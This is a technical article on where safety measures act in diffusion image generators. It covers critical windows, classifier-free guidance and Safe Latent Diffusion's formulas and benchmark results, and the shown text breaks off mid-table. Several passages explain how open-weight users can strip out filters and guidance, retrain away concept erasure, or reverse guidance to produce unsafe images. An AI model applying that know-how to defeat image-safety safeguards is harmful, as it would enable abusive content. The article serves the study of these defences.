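# Safety interventions at the early stages of coarse-to-fine generation

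## How images and text are generated in stages, and where safety measures can act

Coarse-to-fine generation produces an image or a text in stages, settling the broad content before the detail. Most current image generators work this way. They are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over a few dozen steps, and the first steps largely determine what the picture will show. Developers want to keep such models from producing sexual or violent images, deepfakes and copies of an artist's style, among other things. They can use an output filter, a classifier that blocks the finished output if it looks unsafe, or they can act earlier, while the generator is still settling the content. Whether early action is harder to circumvent than a check at the end depends a good deal on who runs the model and on what counts as circumvention.

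### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns from damaged pictures. In the training recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, a program takes a training image, mixes in a random amount of noise, and trains a neural network to estimate the noise it added. In a common notation the mixture is

x_t = α_t · x_0 + σ_t · ε

where x_0 is the clean image, ε is the noise, and α_t and σ_t set how much of each goes in. Training reduces the squared difference between the true noise and the network's estimate, which is called the noise prediction. Some newer models predict the clean image or a quantity called velocity instead. Lim and Gandelsman (2026), in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, treat these as equivalent ways of setting up the same task.

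To make a new picture, the sampler (the program that runs the trained network) works in the other direction. It starts from pure noise, then repeatedly uses the network to predict the noise and removes part of it. Each pass is called a denoising step. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and added a little fresh noise after each one except the last. Later samplers often need 50 or fewer. Early steps are those near pure noise, and late steps are those near the finished picture. Papers differ in which end they number from, so a low step number can mean an early step in one paper and a late step in another.

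Many systems run this loop on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, instead of on pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks made up of an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that reconstructs it. Stable Diffusion, a family of image models with public weights, grew out of this work. For a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, version 1.5 uses a latent of 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 for the pixels themselves. All the denoising happens in the latent, and a single pass through the decoder then produces the picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and cross-attention layers let each region of the latent draw on those numbers at every step.

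An ordinary image classifier therefore has nothing useful to look at during generation, because the unfinished sample is a noisy latent. What a monitor can use is the clean estimate, the model's one-step guess at the finished sample. It comes from rearranging the mixture formula, with the noise prediction ε_θ in place of the true noise:

x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t · ε_θ) / α_t

In theory, the clean estimate is the average of all the clean images that could lie under the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. Early on, many images could, so the estimate is blurred and generic. Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, followed the clean estimate for the prompt "a portrait of an aristocrat". A face-like shape came first, then blobs for the body and for hat or hair. Rough facial features, colours and facial hair followed, the blob above the face turned into a hat,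 and the fine detail of skin and clothes came last. The noisy sample gives the misleading impression that a complete picture is slowly emerging from behind the noise.

It is less clear how soon the clean estimate becomes informative. Wang and Vastola saw a rough outline at the very first step. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, found no visual clue there, although they could already read part of the layout from the network's internal activations. The two groups used neighbouring versions of Stable Diffusion, so their findings probably differ because of the prompts and what each group counted as visible. Either way, a monitor that checks only clean estimates may lag behind the information already present in the network's activations.

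The remaining piece is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they withheld the conditioning information (for a text-to-image model, the prompt) at random from some examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At each denoising step the sampler computes both predictions and amplifies the difference. In the form most software uses:

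ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + w · [ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅)]

Here c is the prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt and w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, at w = 1 the sampler follows the ordinary prompted prediction, and above 1 it exaggerates whatever the prompt changes. High values make the picture match the prompt more closely, but they reduce variety and sometimes oversaturate the colours. Ho and Salimans define w as one less than the commonly quoted scale, so 7.5 in most software is 6.5 in their paper.

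The same arithmetic can steer a sample away from unwanted content if a description of that content, called a negative prompt, replaces the empty prompt. Safety guidance extends this idea by adding a push away from a concept or a set of unwanted examples. The intervention happens entirely during sampling and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### One prompt over 50 steps

In *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that conflict with what a model tends to generate, such as "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday". They mainly tested FLUX.1 [dev], an image generator from Black Forest Labs, running it for 50 steps.

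By their account, steps 0 to 2 settle the layout and the main areas of colour. The model associates howling wolves with night, and its early estimates of the clean image already show a night scene with a moon. Steps 3 to 6 settle the shape, size, pose and position of the objects, and steps 7 to 10 settle their identity and material. The other 39 steps add fine detail. The word "midday" stays in the prompt throughout, but the later steps do not change the night scene to day once it has formed.

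The researchers then began with a prompt about a dog and a bird and switched to the full prompt partway. The scene stayed in daylight, but the animals became a wolf and a bat, so at the switch the sky was already fixed while the species could still change. Commitment, the point after which a feature is very unlikely to change, comes at different times for different features of one picture. A safety measure that acted only in steps 0 to 2 could change the setting without determining what the objects in it become.

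The researchers wrote these step ranges into the instructions for a language model that plans the prompt changes. The ranges are working rules rather than measurements, but they hold up reasonably well. On 100 difficult prompts, the method scored 62.1 for how well the images matched the text, on a scale from 20 to 100, while FLUX alone scored 44.3. Shifting the switching points by up to one step left the score almost unchanged, and shifting them by up to two lowered it to 58.5.

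The ranges do not apply to every model. *Approximate Caching for Efficiently Serving Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that an older latent diffusion model sets the layout in roughly the first 20% of steps and the colours within 40%, and that a new prompt has no effect after about half the steps. On FLUX, only fine detail is left after about a fifth of the steps. A step number therefore means little without the model and its noise schedule, which determines how much noise remains at each step.

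### Two ways of writing text

Most language models generate text in the order it is read, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They select each token based on the prompt and all the tokens so far, and they do not go back to change earlier ones.

A diffusion language model starts from a row of masked positions. At each step the network predicts a token for every position, and the sampler writes in some of the predictions and leaves the other positions masked. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Token Positions* that the order in which tokens are generated can therefore differ from their order in the reply. If the reply is "The capital of France is Paris", the model could write "Paris" in its first step and "The" in its last. "Early" can mean either the opening words of a reply or the opening steps of generation, and a safety measure aimed at the opening words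 is different from one aimed at the opening steps.

Text and image models also differ in how firmly they fix each part of the output during generation. In the masked models that Wang and colleagues describe, as in left-to-right generation, a token stays once the sampler has written it. In an image model, every number in the latent can change until the last step, so a feature is committed only in the sense that later steps are very unlikely to alter it. Findings about early steps in one kind of model are therefore at best suggestive for the other.

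### Where a safety measure can act

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts safety methods for image models by the component they alter. Adding the training data and the finished output, and dividing the denoising steps into early and late, gives six places to intervene. The table covers the case where anyone can download the model's weights.

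| Where it acts | What the measure does | What a user with the weights can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves unwanted material out before training | Train the missing material back in |
| Weights | Changes the trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept (concept erasure) | Retrain, or go back to an unaltered copy if one is in circulation |
| Prompt | Rejects or rewrites the prompt, or edits its numerical encoding | Delete the code |
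| Early steps | Steers the sample while its content is still open, or checks the clean estimate | Delete the code, or set its strength to zero |
| Late steps | Steers or checks a sample whose content has mostly settled | Delete the code, or set its strength to zero |
| Finished output | Blocks the output if a classifier judges it unsafe | Delete the code |

When people use a model through a service, only the operator can switch off these safety measures. Users control the prompt and any settings the service exposes. If the service also lets them train the model further on their own images, the operator gives up some of its control over the measures.

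As the table shows, acting early in generation does not make safety guidance harder to remove from a public model. The guidance is in the same replaceable code as the output filter, and someone who has the weights can remove either with a small edit. Kim and Qi consider it an advantage that sampling-time methods leave the weights unchanged and so adapt easily to different models, but this also makes the methods easy to remove. Measures in the data or the weights cannot simply be switched off. Undoing them usually takes example images, computing time and some skill, and experiments are needed to determine how much of each.

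Kim and Qi also describe attacks that need access to the model's internals as rare in the real world. That seems right for closed services, but less plausible for Stable Diffusion, the survey's main example, since anyone who downloads it has such access.

### What "more robust" can mean

Calling one safety measure more robust than another can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

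The mildest claim is that the measure works on ordinary prompts from people who are not trying to defeat it. Researchers often test this by checking for sexual and other unsafe content with I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts from real users. A measure that prevents accidental unsafe output is useful even if a determined person could get past it.

A stronger claim is that the measure withstands hostile prompts, which a person writes or uses a program to find in order to elicit the unwanted content. How hard this test is depends largely on what the attacker knew. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. A fixed list of hostile prompts collected against earlier systems is an easier test, and a good result on it may not last.

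The strongest claim is that the measure still works against someone who controls the model and can retrain it or rewrite the sampling loop. Such a person can simply remove output filters and safety guidance, so only measures in the data or the weights are worth testing against this claim. The claim hardly matters for a company that runs a closed service unless the weights leak. For that company, the comparison between early steering and a final filter depends on the two weaker claims.

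Most of the numbers behind such claims are attack success rates (ASR), the share of hostile or harmful prompts that still yield unsafe output, so lower is safer. Wang and colleagues compute ASR for text, using Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to classify the output. Kim and Qi use a similar measure for images, confusingly called the "erasure success rate". It is the share of images in which a classifier still finds the erased concept, so a low value means the erasure worked.

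An ASR depends on the choice of prompts and on the classifier that labels the outputs. If the classifier misses stylised or partial depictions, the defence looks better than it is. The ASR also counts a borderline picture the same as an extreme one, and leaves out harmless requests that the defence spoils. It usually describes single attempts, but an attacker can try again. With an ASR of 5% and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is about 64%.

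Researchers commonly use FID, the Fréchet inception distance, to check whether a safety measure has damaged the model's ordinary output. It compares generated and real images as groups. A standard image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of features, and the calculation compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features in the real set (r) and the generated set (g):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

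A lower FID means the generated images are closer to real images, but the score depends on the reference set. Ho and colleagues reported 3.17 for one model against its training images and 5.24 for the same model against held-out test images, so FID values from different papers are often not comparable. FID is also calculated from a classifier's features, so Ho and Salimans worried that a method that steers with a classifier might improve the score merely by exploiting the weaknesses of classifiers. They got a similar trade-off between quality and variety without any classifier, which eases the worry for their own method, but the worry is still reasonable for others.

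FID also doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt, so many papers add a CLIP score, which uses a separate network to rate the match between image and text. Neither score detects local damage well. For example, erasing Van Gogh's style may distort a model's imitations of painters with similar styles, but an average over thousands of everyday scenes would barely change. Kim and Qi list such side effects among the topics that existing benchmarks cover too little.

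## When the content of an image is decided

The step ranges for the wolf and the bat are working rules for one model. Theory published since 2024 explains why such ranges exist and, for simple kinds of data, where they fall. Its central idea is the critical window, a short stretch of the generation process during which a given feature of the output goes from undecided to fixed.

### Finding a window by adding noise

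Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, define the window through an experiment in which they add noise to a finished picture, such as one of a brown cat, and the model denoises the result. With a little noise, the same cat comes back with small changes in texture, while with a lot of noise the result could be any picture the model can make. In between, there may be a noise level from which the model produces cats of every colour, but only cats. At that level the species is decided but the colour is still open. Ordinary generation passes through the same noise levels from high to low, so it decides the species before the colour.

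The mathematical version treats the model's output as a mixture of groups. Let A be the starting group (brown cats) and B a larger group that contains it (all cats). Total variation distance measures how far apart two groups are. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. For a small number ε, the theorem requires two things of a noise level:

- After noising, A and B are nearly indistinguishable, with a distance of at most ε.
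- After noising, B and everything outside B are still almost completely separate, with a distance of at least 1 − ε².

If both hold, then noising pictures from A and denoising them gives a distribution close to B:

distance from B ≤ ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

W is the share of the model's output outside B divided by the share inside it. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) proved this version of the theorem, which assumes nothing about the shape of the data and gives a bound that does not grow with the number of pixels. Li and Chen's earlier theorem covered only mixtures of strongly log-concave distributions, each with a single peak and tails that fall off at least as fast as a bell curve's. Its error bound also grew with the dimension of the data.

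The newer proof uses the fact that denoising cannot make two nearly identical noisy distributions easier to tell apart, so A and B give nearly the same results. By Bayes' rule, if noisy cats hardly overlap with noisy pictures of other things, a noisy cat almost certainly came from a picture of a cat, and the model will almost always turn it back into one.

The theorem does not guarantee that any noise level meets both conditions, and if none does, the theorem is vacuous. The factor W also loosens the bound for rare features, which is a problem for safety uses because unsafe pictures are often a small minority of what a model makes from ordinary prompts. If half of a model's pictures have the feature in question, W is 1 and the bound is about 1.7ε. If one picture in a hundred has it, W is 99 and the bound is about 71ε, so the groups must be much more cleanly separated before the bound is informative.

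The theorem also requires the sampler to exactly reverse the noising process. Li and colleagues avoid the problem of training error by applying the theorem to whatever distribution the sampler produces, and the result then also covers language models, with deleted words in place of noise. Classifier-free guidance is harder to accommodate because it amplifies the prompt's effect at every step, so the sampler generally no longer reverses the noising of any fixed distribution. The theorem therefore explains the pattern well in the guided image generators in common use, but does not guarantee it.

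### Two clusters, worked through

Suppose the data form two equally large round clusters, N(μ, I) and N(−μ, I), which are bell curves of unit width centred at μ and −μ. Noise enters as

x_t = e^(−t) · x_0 + √(1 − e^(−2t)) · ε

where ε now stands for the noise, as in the mixture formula for diffusion models. Large t means a lot of noise, so generation runs from large t down to 0. The noised clusters keep their unit width, because e^(−2t) + (1 − e^(−2t)) = 1, but their centres move in to a distance of e^(−t)‖μ‖ from the midpoint. For a noisy sample x, the log-odds that it belongs to the right-hand cluster (the one at μ) are 2e^(−t) μ·x. Averaged over samples that do belong to it, they are 2e^(−2t)‖μ‖².

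With ‖μ‖ = 20 the numbers are as follows.

| Noise time t | Distance of each centre from the midpoint | Mean log-odds of the right cluster | How often the best guess is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 64% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 2 | 2.71 | 14.7 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 7.36 | 108 | practically always |

The choice between clusters is nearly even at t = 5 and almost certain by t = 2. It is made in a window around t = ln 20 ≈ 3, where the distance from a cluster's centre to the midpoint equals the width of a cluster. Doubling the separation of the clusters moves this window earlier in generation by ln 2 ≈ 0.7 without lengthening it. Adding dimensions in which the clusters do not differ has no effect. Li and colleagues derive outer limits for the window, which are t ≈ 6.0 and t ≈ 1.6 for an error parameter of 0.1. Because these limits are guarantees, they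 span more than the range where most of the change happens.

*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) identifies the same moment by a different method and calls it speciation, the point at which samples separate into classes. The test runs the sampler down to time t, copies the unfinished sample, and continues the two copies with independent noise. The chance that both copies end in the same class rises from one half when the copy is made at high noise to one when it is made at low noise. For the two clusters above, this chance is about 0.775 at t = ln 20.

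Their general formula needs only one number from the data, the variance Λ along the direction in which the data vary most:

Λ · e^(−2t) = 1, or t = ½ ln Λ

Noising shrinks the differences between classes and adds random variation of about one unit in every direction. The formula gives the time when the differences and the random variation are equal, after which the noise hides the class. For the two clusters, Λ is 401, so the formula again gives t ≈ 3.0.

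Biroli and colleagues say their derivation has the rigour of theoretical physics, which is less than that of a mathematical proof. It assumes clearly distinct classes, very high-dimensional data and a perfectly trained model. They tested it on networks they trained on pairs of image classes, such as pandas and seashores, and used a classifier to label the results. The predicted times ranged from 0.56 to 2.05, and once they rescaled time by the prediction, the curves for different datasets looked much alike. For ImageNet pictures, the prediction was 0.56 at 16 pixels across and 1.25 at 32 pixels, so the class separated at a higher noise level, and therefore earlier in generation, in the larger pictures. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the formula to data made of discrete symbols and finds the same phases.

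### Measurements on image generators

Large text-to-image models have no fixed list of classes, so researchers have looked for other signs that the content has settled. In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) developed a training method for image generators that they wanted to apply at the steps where each model fixes its objects and their arrangement. To find those steps, they computed the clean estimate at every step and used CLIP to score how well it matched the prompt. The score climbs steeply and then levels off. They fitted a smooth curve to the average scores and took the point of greatest curvature as the bend where the score starts to level off.

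The bend came about 11% of the way through denoising in SD3.5-Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. In a 50-step run, that is after roughly 6, 7 and 11 steps. By then the decoded estimates showed the main layout.

The bend shows when the prompt's content becomes legible in the clean estimate, but the sampler may have settled some of that content earlier. Tinaz and colleagues could roughly forecast the layout from the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the very first step. The predicted and actual areas of the objects overlapped with a score of 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match, and the accuracy of the forecasts levelled off by the midpoint of the run. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in Stable Diffusion 2 the coarse layout appears and stabilises in the internal features about 20% to 30% of the way through.

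A prompt-matching score also misses details that the prompt leaves open. If the prompt asks for a car, the score does not measure whether the car is red or blue. Li and Chen studied when such details are decided in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 250 pictures of cars, added noise at levels up to 490 on a scale of 500, denoised them, and used CLIP to label the results. The share of pictures that kept their original background fell by 25% between levels 480 and 490, and the share that kept the car's size fell by 15% between 470 and 490. Colour changed more gradually, mostly between 450 and 470. Because generation runs from high noise to low, the background settles in roughly the first 2% to 4% of the steps and the colour at 6% to 10%.

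A second test used 200 portraits of laboratory technicians and a scale of 100. Agreement on the person's apparent gender fell from over 80% to about 50% between levels 80 and 84, which suggests that gender is decided 16% to 20% of the way through the run. Both experiments are small, with one prompt each and CLIP as the only judge, but the windows for background and gender are far enough apart that the difference is probably real.

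### Each feature has its own window

In the theory, the order in which generation chooses between groups depends on how far apart they are. Li and Chen illustrate this with four clusters on a line, centred at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. By the two-cluster rule, generation chooses between left and right at about t = ln 15,000 ≈ 9.6, and later chooses between the two neighbours on that side at about t = ln 100 ≈ 4.6. Features that change more of the latent settle earlier, but they may not be the ones that matter for safety. Changing the background can alter far more of an image than adding the small object or exposed body part that makes it unacceptable.

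The order also depends on how the noise destroys information. Li and colleagues construct examples in which changing the sequence in which parts of a sample are hidden can produce any order of decisions. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses models that generate two linked kinds of data together. In these models, the link splits class separation into two moments, one for what the two kinds share and one for how they differ.

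Recent image generators also appear to settle different kinds of content at different steps. Yu and Lu used FLUX.2-dev to make 64 pictures for each of ten difficult prompts, then compared the network's activations for correct and incorrect pictures at steps 3, 7, 14 and 21 of 50. The difference for spatial relations was strongest at step 3 and then declined. The difference for the number of objects was clearest at step 7, and differences for attributes such as colour or material were broad from step 7 onwards. These are correlations, and measurements at four steps show the timing only roughly.

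Tinaz and colleagues went further by finding directions in the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that correspond to recognisable concepts and strengthening them at different stages. In the early stage, they could move a bee, a book or a dog into a chosen quarter of the picture. The same intervention failed at the midpoint, where one attempt to move a large book instead turned a nearby tea cup into a second book. They also tried to change the style. Strengthening a "cartoon" direction early on rearranged the scene without making it look like a cartoon, while doing so at the midpoint produced the cartoon look without changing the arrangement. Near the end, neither kind of intervention did more than change the texture.

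The early steps are the right place to control layout, but a method meant to suppress an artist's style may need to act later. Whether a step usefully counts as "early" therefore depends on the feature being controlled.

Some features may have no sharp window. Li and Chen point out that their theorems need well-separated groups, whereas colour, height and orientation vary continuously. They expect that turning an orange car red or yellow takes less noise than turning it purple. Violence and sexual explicitness also seem to be matters of degree, so a safety measure may have to deal with features that are decided gradually rather than all at once.

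### Whether to intervene where the decision falls

The theorems describe how much information a noisy sample contains about the finished one. They do not address steering, so they do not establish that the best time to change a feature is when the sampler settles it.

The two-cluster example can be extended with an intervention that takes a typical sample from the right-hand cluster, at its noised centre, and pushes it one unit to the left at a single moment. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, a push at t = 5 lowers the chance that the sample ends on the right from 51% to 44%. A push at t = 3 lowers it from 88% to 50%, and a push at t = 1 has no noticeable effect. With this sampler the inference holds, and a push inside the window has the largest effect. The noise added after a very early push removes most of its effect.

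The best time to push is different for the many samplers that add no fresh noise. With these samplers, a sample in this symmetrical example stays on the side of the midpoint where it starts. A one-unit push moves about 68% of the right-hand samples across the midpoint at t = 5, 48% at t = 3 and practically none at t = 1, so the earliest push works best. A separate theorem about safety guidance also supports acting earlier, under its own assumptions. Late pushes fail with both kinds of sampler, but how early to act depends partly on the sampler.

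The example also assumes that the direction of the push is known. A real method has to get it from the model, which may not supply a good one early in the run. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps. The network's attention for the word "glasses" settled on the woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but took until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The two prompts interact only through the subtraction, so the negative prompt has nothing to remove until the ordinary prompt has begun to form a face.

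Applying a negative prompt too early could add the object it was meant to exclude. In one example, using "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps put glasses in a picture that otherwise had none. Ban and colleagues explain that subtracting an object's pattern from a featureless background leaves a trace of its shape, much as adding the pattern would. Noise predictions at successive steps are also very similar, so the trace can persist after the negative prompt stops. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) uses this persistence to keep pictures away from conventional designs.

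Removing an object took the fewest steps when the negative prompt began somewhat later. In one case, a negative prompt that began at the first step needed about ten steps to remove the object, while one that began at the sixth needed about four. Negative prompts that began after about step 11 no longer worked. Ban and colleagues therefore applied the negative prompt from steps 5 to 15 by default. On thousands of everyday prompts, this was about 85% as successful at removing objects as a negative prompt applied throughout, as judged by GPT-4V, or 81% as judged by people. It also usually left the rest of the picture closer to the original.

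That is a good trade for someone editing a photograph. Although the middle steps had the most effect per step, the full run removed more objects, with larger changes elsewhere in the image. Someone trying to prevent unsafe pictures would probably prefer the full run.

The rest of the network can also counteract an intervention. Tinaz and colleagues needed a large intervention strength in the early stage. They suspect that connections bypassing the edited layer, along with the unprompted half of classifier-free guidance, carried the original information past the edit. A stronger intervention is more likely to disturb harmless parts of the image.

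Training methods that target particular steps offer some further evidence. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (Park and Park, 2025) examines which steps are best for making a model forget training images. Its measurements suggest that the steps before class separation are best when a prompt triggers the memorised content. The studies it collects place that separation between 500 and 800 on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise. The middle steps matter more for stopping the model from reconstructing a single training image without a prompt. In a small experiment on artificial data, forgetting only at the late steps damaged quality without removing the targeted samples.

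Yu and Lu's training method also made pictures follow complicated prompts more closely. However, every version they compared in detail used the same early steps, so their comparisons do not show whether other steps would have done worse.

The largest gap between the theory and its use in safety arises when the prompt explicitly asks for unsafe content. A critical window is the range of steps in which a sample settles into one of several groups of images that the model would produce without intervention. An ambiguous prompt may leave open whether a figure is clothed, so guidance can influence that choice. If the prompt explicitly asks for nudity, nearly all the images the model associates with it are unsafe, and there may be no such choice at any step. Safety guidance then has to move the sample toward images the model rarely produces for that prompt, and counteract the prompt's influence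 at every remaining step. Critical windows are therefore a better argument for early steering against accidental unsafe output than against deliberate requests for it.

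## Safe latent diffusion and later methods that steer during sampling

Safety guidance began as a way to reduce unsafe output that users had not asked for. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on short prompts such as "japanese body" for 50 countries, with 100 pictures for each country. None of the prompts asked for nudity, but about 35% of the pictures showed it, including over 75% of those for Japan. The model had learned the association from web images, and its developers had not removed the ones already marked as potentially inappropriate.

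Safe latent diffusion pushes the sample away from a written list of harms during denoising. It uses the model's own response to the list to determine the direction of the push, so it needs no extra training or separate classifier.

### How the push works

To the two noise predictions of classifier-free guidance, written here as ε_∅ (no prompt) and ε_p (the user's prompt), safe latent diffusion adds a third, ε_S, for a text that describes what to avoid. The default text lists 20 harms, including violence, nudity and theft. The sampler then treats each number in the latent separately:

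1. It computes the difference d = ε_p − ε_S.
2. If d is at or above a threshold λ, it sets the scale μ to 0 and leaves this element alone.
3. Otherwise it sets μ to s_S · |d|, with a cap at 1. The constant s_S is the safety guidance scale.
4. It computes the push γ = μ · (ε_S − ε_∅), which points the way the list of harms would move the prediction.
5. It subtracts the push inside the usual guidance formula, where s_g is the ordinary guidance scale:

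ε̄ = ε_∅ + s_g · (ε_p − ε_∅ − γ)

Suppose that for one element the predictions are 0.10 without a prompt, 0.14 with the prompt and 0.15 with the list of harms, and that the ordinary guidance scale is 7.5. Without safety guidance, the result is 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40. The medium setting has λ = 0.01 and s_S = 1,000. Since d = 0.14 − 0.15 = −0.01 is below the threshold, safety guidance applies, and the cap reduces its scale from 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 to 1. The push is therefore 1 × (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.05, and the result is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.04 − 0.05) = 0.025. The prompt and the list of harms move this element in the same direction by similar amounts, and the push cancels the prompt's effect and slightly reverses it.

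The published formula for the scale contains a misprint. Both the equation and the pseudo-code give max(1, s_S · |d|), which would make 1 the minimum. But Schramowski and colleagues describe the scale as clipped and write that a larger s_S sets more values to 1, which is true only of min(1, s_S · |d|). Yu and Moon (2025) restate the formula with min in *SP-Guard*. The printed version would turn the 0.025 in the example into −3.35.

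The threshold test compares signed numbers, so it can miss elements where the prompt closely follows the list of harms. If the three predictions in the example were −0.10, −0.14 and −0.15, the prompt would follow the list just as closely, but d would be +0.01. That is not below the medium threshold, so the element would get no push. A higher threshold catches more such elements, but also others that have little to do with the harm.

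At the maximum setting, the threshold is 1 and nearly every element passes the test. With the scale at 1 everywhere and no momentum, the formula reduces to ε_∅ + s_g · (ε_p − ε_S). An ordinary negative prompt gives ε_S + s_g · (ε_p − ε_S), which differs only in its first term. This explains why Schramowski and colleagues found that their maximum setting often behaved much like a negative prompt.

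### Why the guidance starts late

Two further parameters control how the push develops over time. The warm-up, δ, is the number of steps the sampler takes before it applies the push. Schramowski and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 steps in a run of about 50, and never more than half the run. They wanted to keep the composition of the picture and change only its unsafe parts. A large push at the start, before the model had built much of the picture, could alter it drastically.

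Safe latent diffusion, usually presented as the standard example of early steering, lets the broad content settle before it intervenes. Its medium setting starts after 10 of 50 steps, by which time an older latent diffusion model has largely fixed the layout but may not have fixed the clothing. In the examples Schramowski and colleagues describe, the medium setting typically turned a nude figure into one wearing a bikini, while the stronger settings produced something closer to a dress.

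Momentum compensates for part of the delay. The sampler keeps a running average ν of earlier pushes and adds a share of it to the current one:

γ_t = μ · (ε_S − ε_∅) + s_m · ν_t

ν_(t+1) = β_m · ν_t + (1 − β_m) · γ_t

If the basic push in an element stays constant, these formulas eventually multiply it by 1/(1 − s_m), which is about 1.4 at the medium setting and 2 at the strong setting. The running average builds up during the warm-up, so the guidance begins at or near its full strength. Schramowski and colleagues intended this for large unsafe areas that had formed during the warm-up and would be harder to remove.

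### The trial on 4,703 prompts

Schramowski and colleagues built the I2P prompts to test the method. They searched Lexica, a public collection of Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, for 26 terms related to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They took up to 250 prompts per term and removed duplicates. An automatic text-scoring service rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter for offensive wording would have missed nearly all of them.

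The researchers generated ten images per prompt at each setting. They counted an image as unsafe if either of two classifiers flagged it: Q16, which covers a broad range of harms, or NudeNet, which they used to detect exposed genitalia. They measured FID separately, on everyday captions.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | s_S | λ | s_m | Unsafe images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
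| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.76 |

A plain negative prompt with the same list of harms gave 18%, better than the weak setting and about the same as the medium one. Only the two strongest settings clearly beat it. At moderate settings, the main advantage of safe latent diffusion is control over how much of the picture changes. The method also leaves the negative prompt free for the user.

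The true shares of unsafe images are probably lower than these figures. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the classifiers' false positive rate is about 9%, the share flagged at the maximum setting, and they assume that most of the images flagged there were harmless. If the classifiers flag 9% of harmless images and miss no unsafe ones, the true shares would be about 33% without guidance, 11% at the medium setting and 4% at the strong setting. All the images flagged at the maximum setting could be false positives, so the trial cannot show whether any unsafe images remained.

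It also does not isolate the effect of timing. The share of unsafe images falls as the warm-up gets shorter, but the guidance also gets stronger and the threshold higher with each setting. Only the maximum setting starts at the first step, and it has 2.5 times the scale and 40 times the threshold of the strong setting. The improvement could come from earlier guidance, stronger guidance or the higher threshold.

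The effect on quality is less certain. FID rose by about four points, but in a survey 59% to 64% of judgements rated the guided picture as equal to or better than the original. Schramowski and colleagues read this as a slight preference for the guided pictures, but because the figure includes "equal" ratings, it is also consistent with no preference. Yu and Moon later retested all four settings on the same model and found a much larger rise in FID, from 19.36 without guidance to 25.83 at the strong setting and 33.85 at the maximum. The share of unsafe images on I2P, averaged over four classifiers, fell from 25% without guidance to 12% at the strong setting and 10% at the maximum. Going from strong to maximum therefore improved safety on ordinary prompts very little and reduced quality a lot.

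Guidance also reduced the bias in the first experiment. At the strong setting, the share of "body" pictures showing nudity fell to about 9% on average and 12% for Japan. Countries with high rates before guidance still tended to have higher rates afterwards.

Filtering sexual images out of the training data reduced unsafe output less than guidance did on this benchmark. Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on data filtered this way, still produced flagged images in 29% of attempts with the sexual prompts, compared with 35% for version 1.4. Maximum guidance lowered these rates to 5% and 6%, respectively. Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all unsafe material from the training data, because the method uses what the model has learned about such material to steer away from it. The model can therefore still produce unsafe images, and the researchers acknowledge that someone could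 reverse the guidance to produce mainly those.

In practice, safe latent diffusion supplements an output filter. The version described in Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* offers the four settings and lets whoever runs the code edit the list of harms. MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a version for another framework, also passes the finished image to a classifier and returns a black image if the classifier flags it. Schramowski and colleagues recommend combining safe latent diffusion with an output filter for sensitive uses, such as services for children.

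### One merged list can weaken the push

The default list covers many kinds of harm at once. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is safer than using a shorter list. The researchers ran safe latent diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different parts of the list, using 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts, and measured the share of harmful images.

| Harms on the list | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
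|---|---|---|
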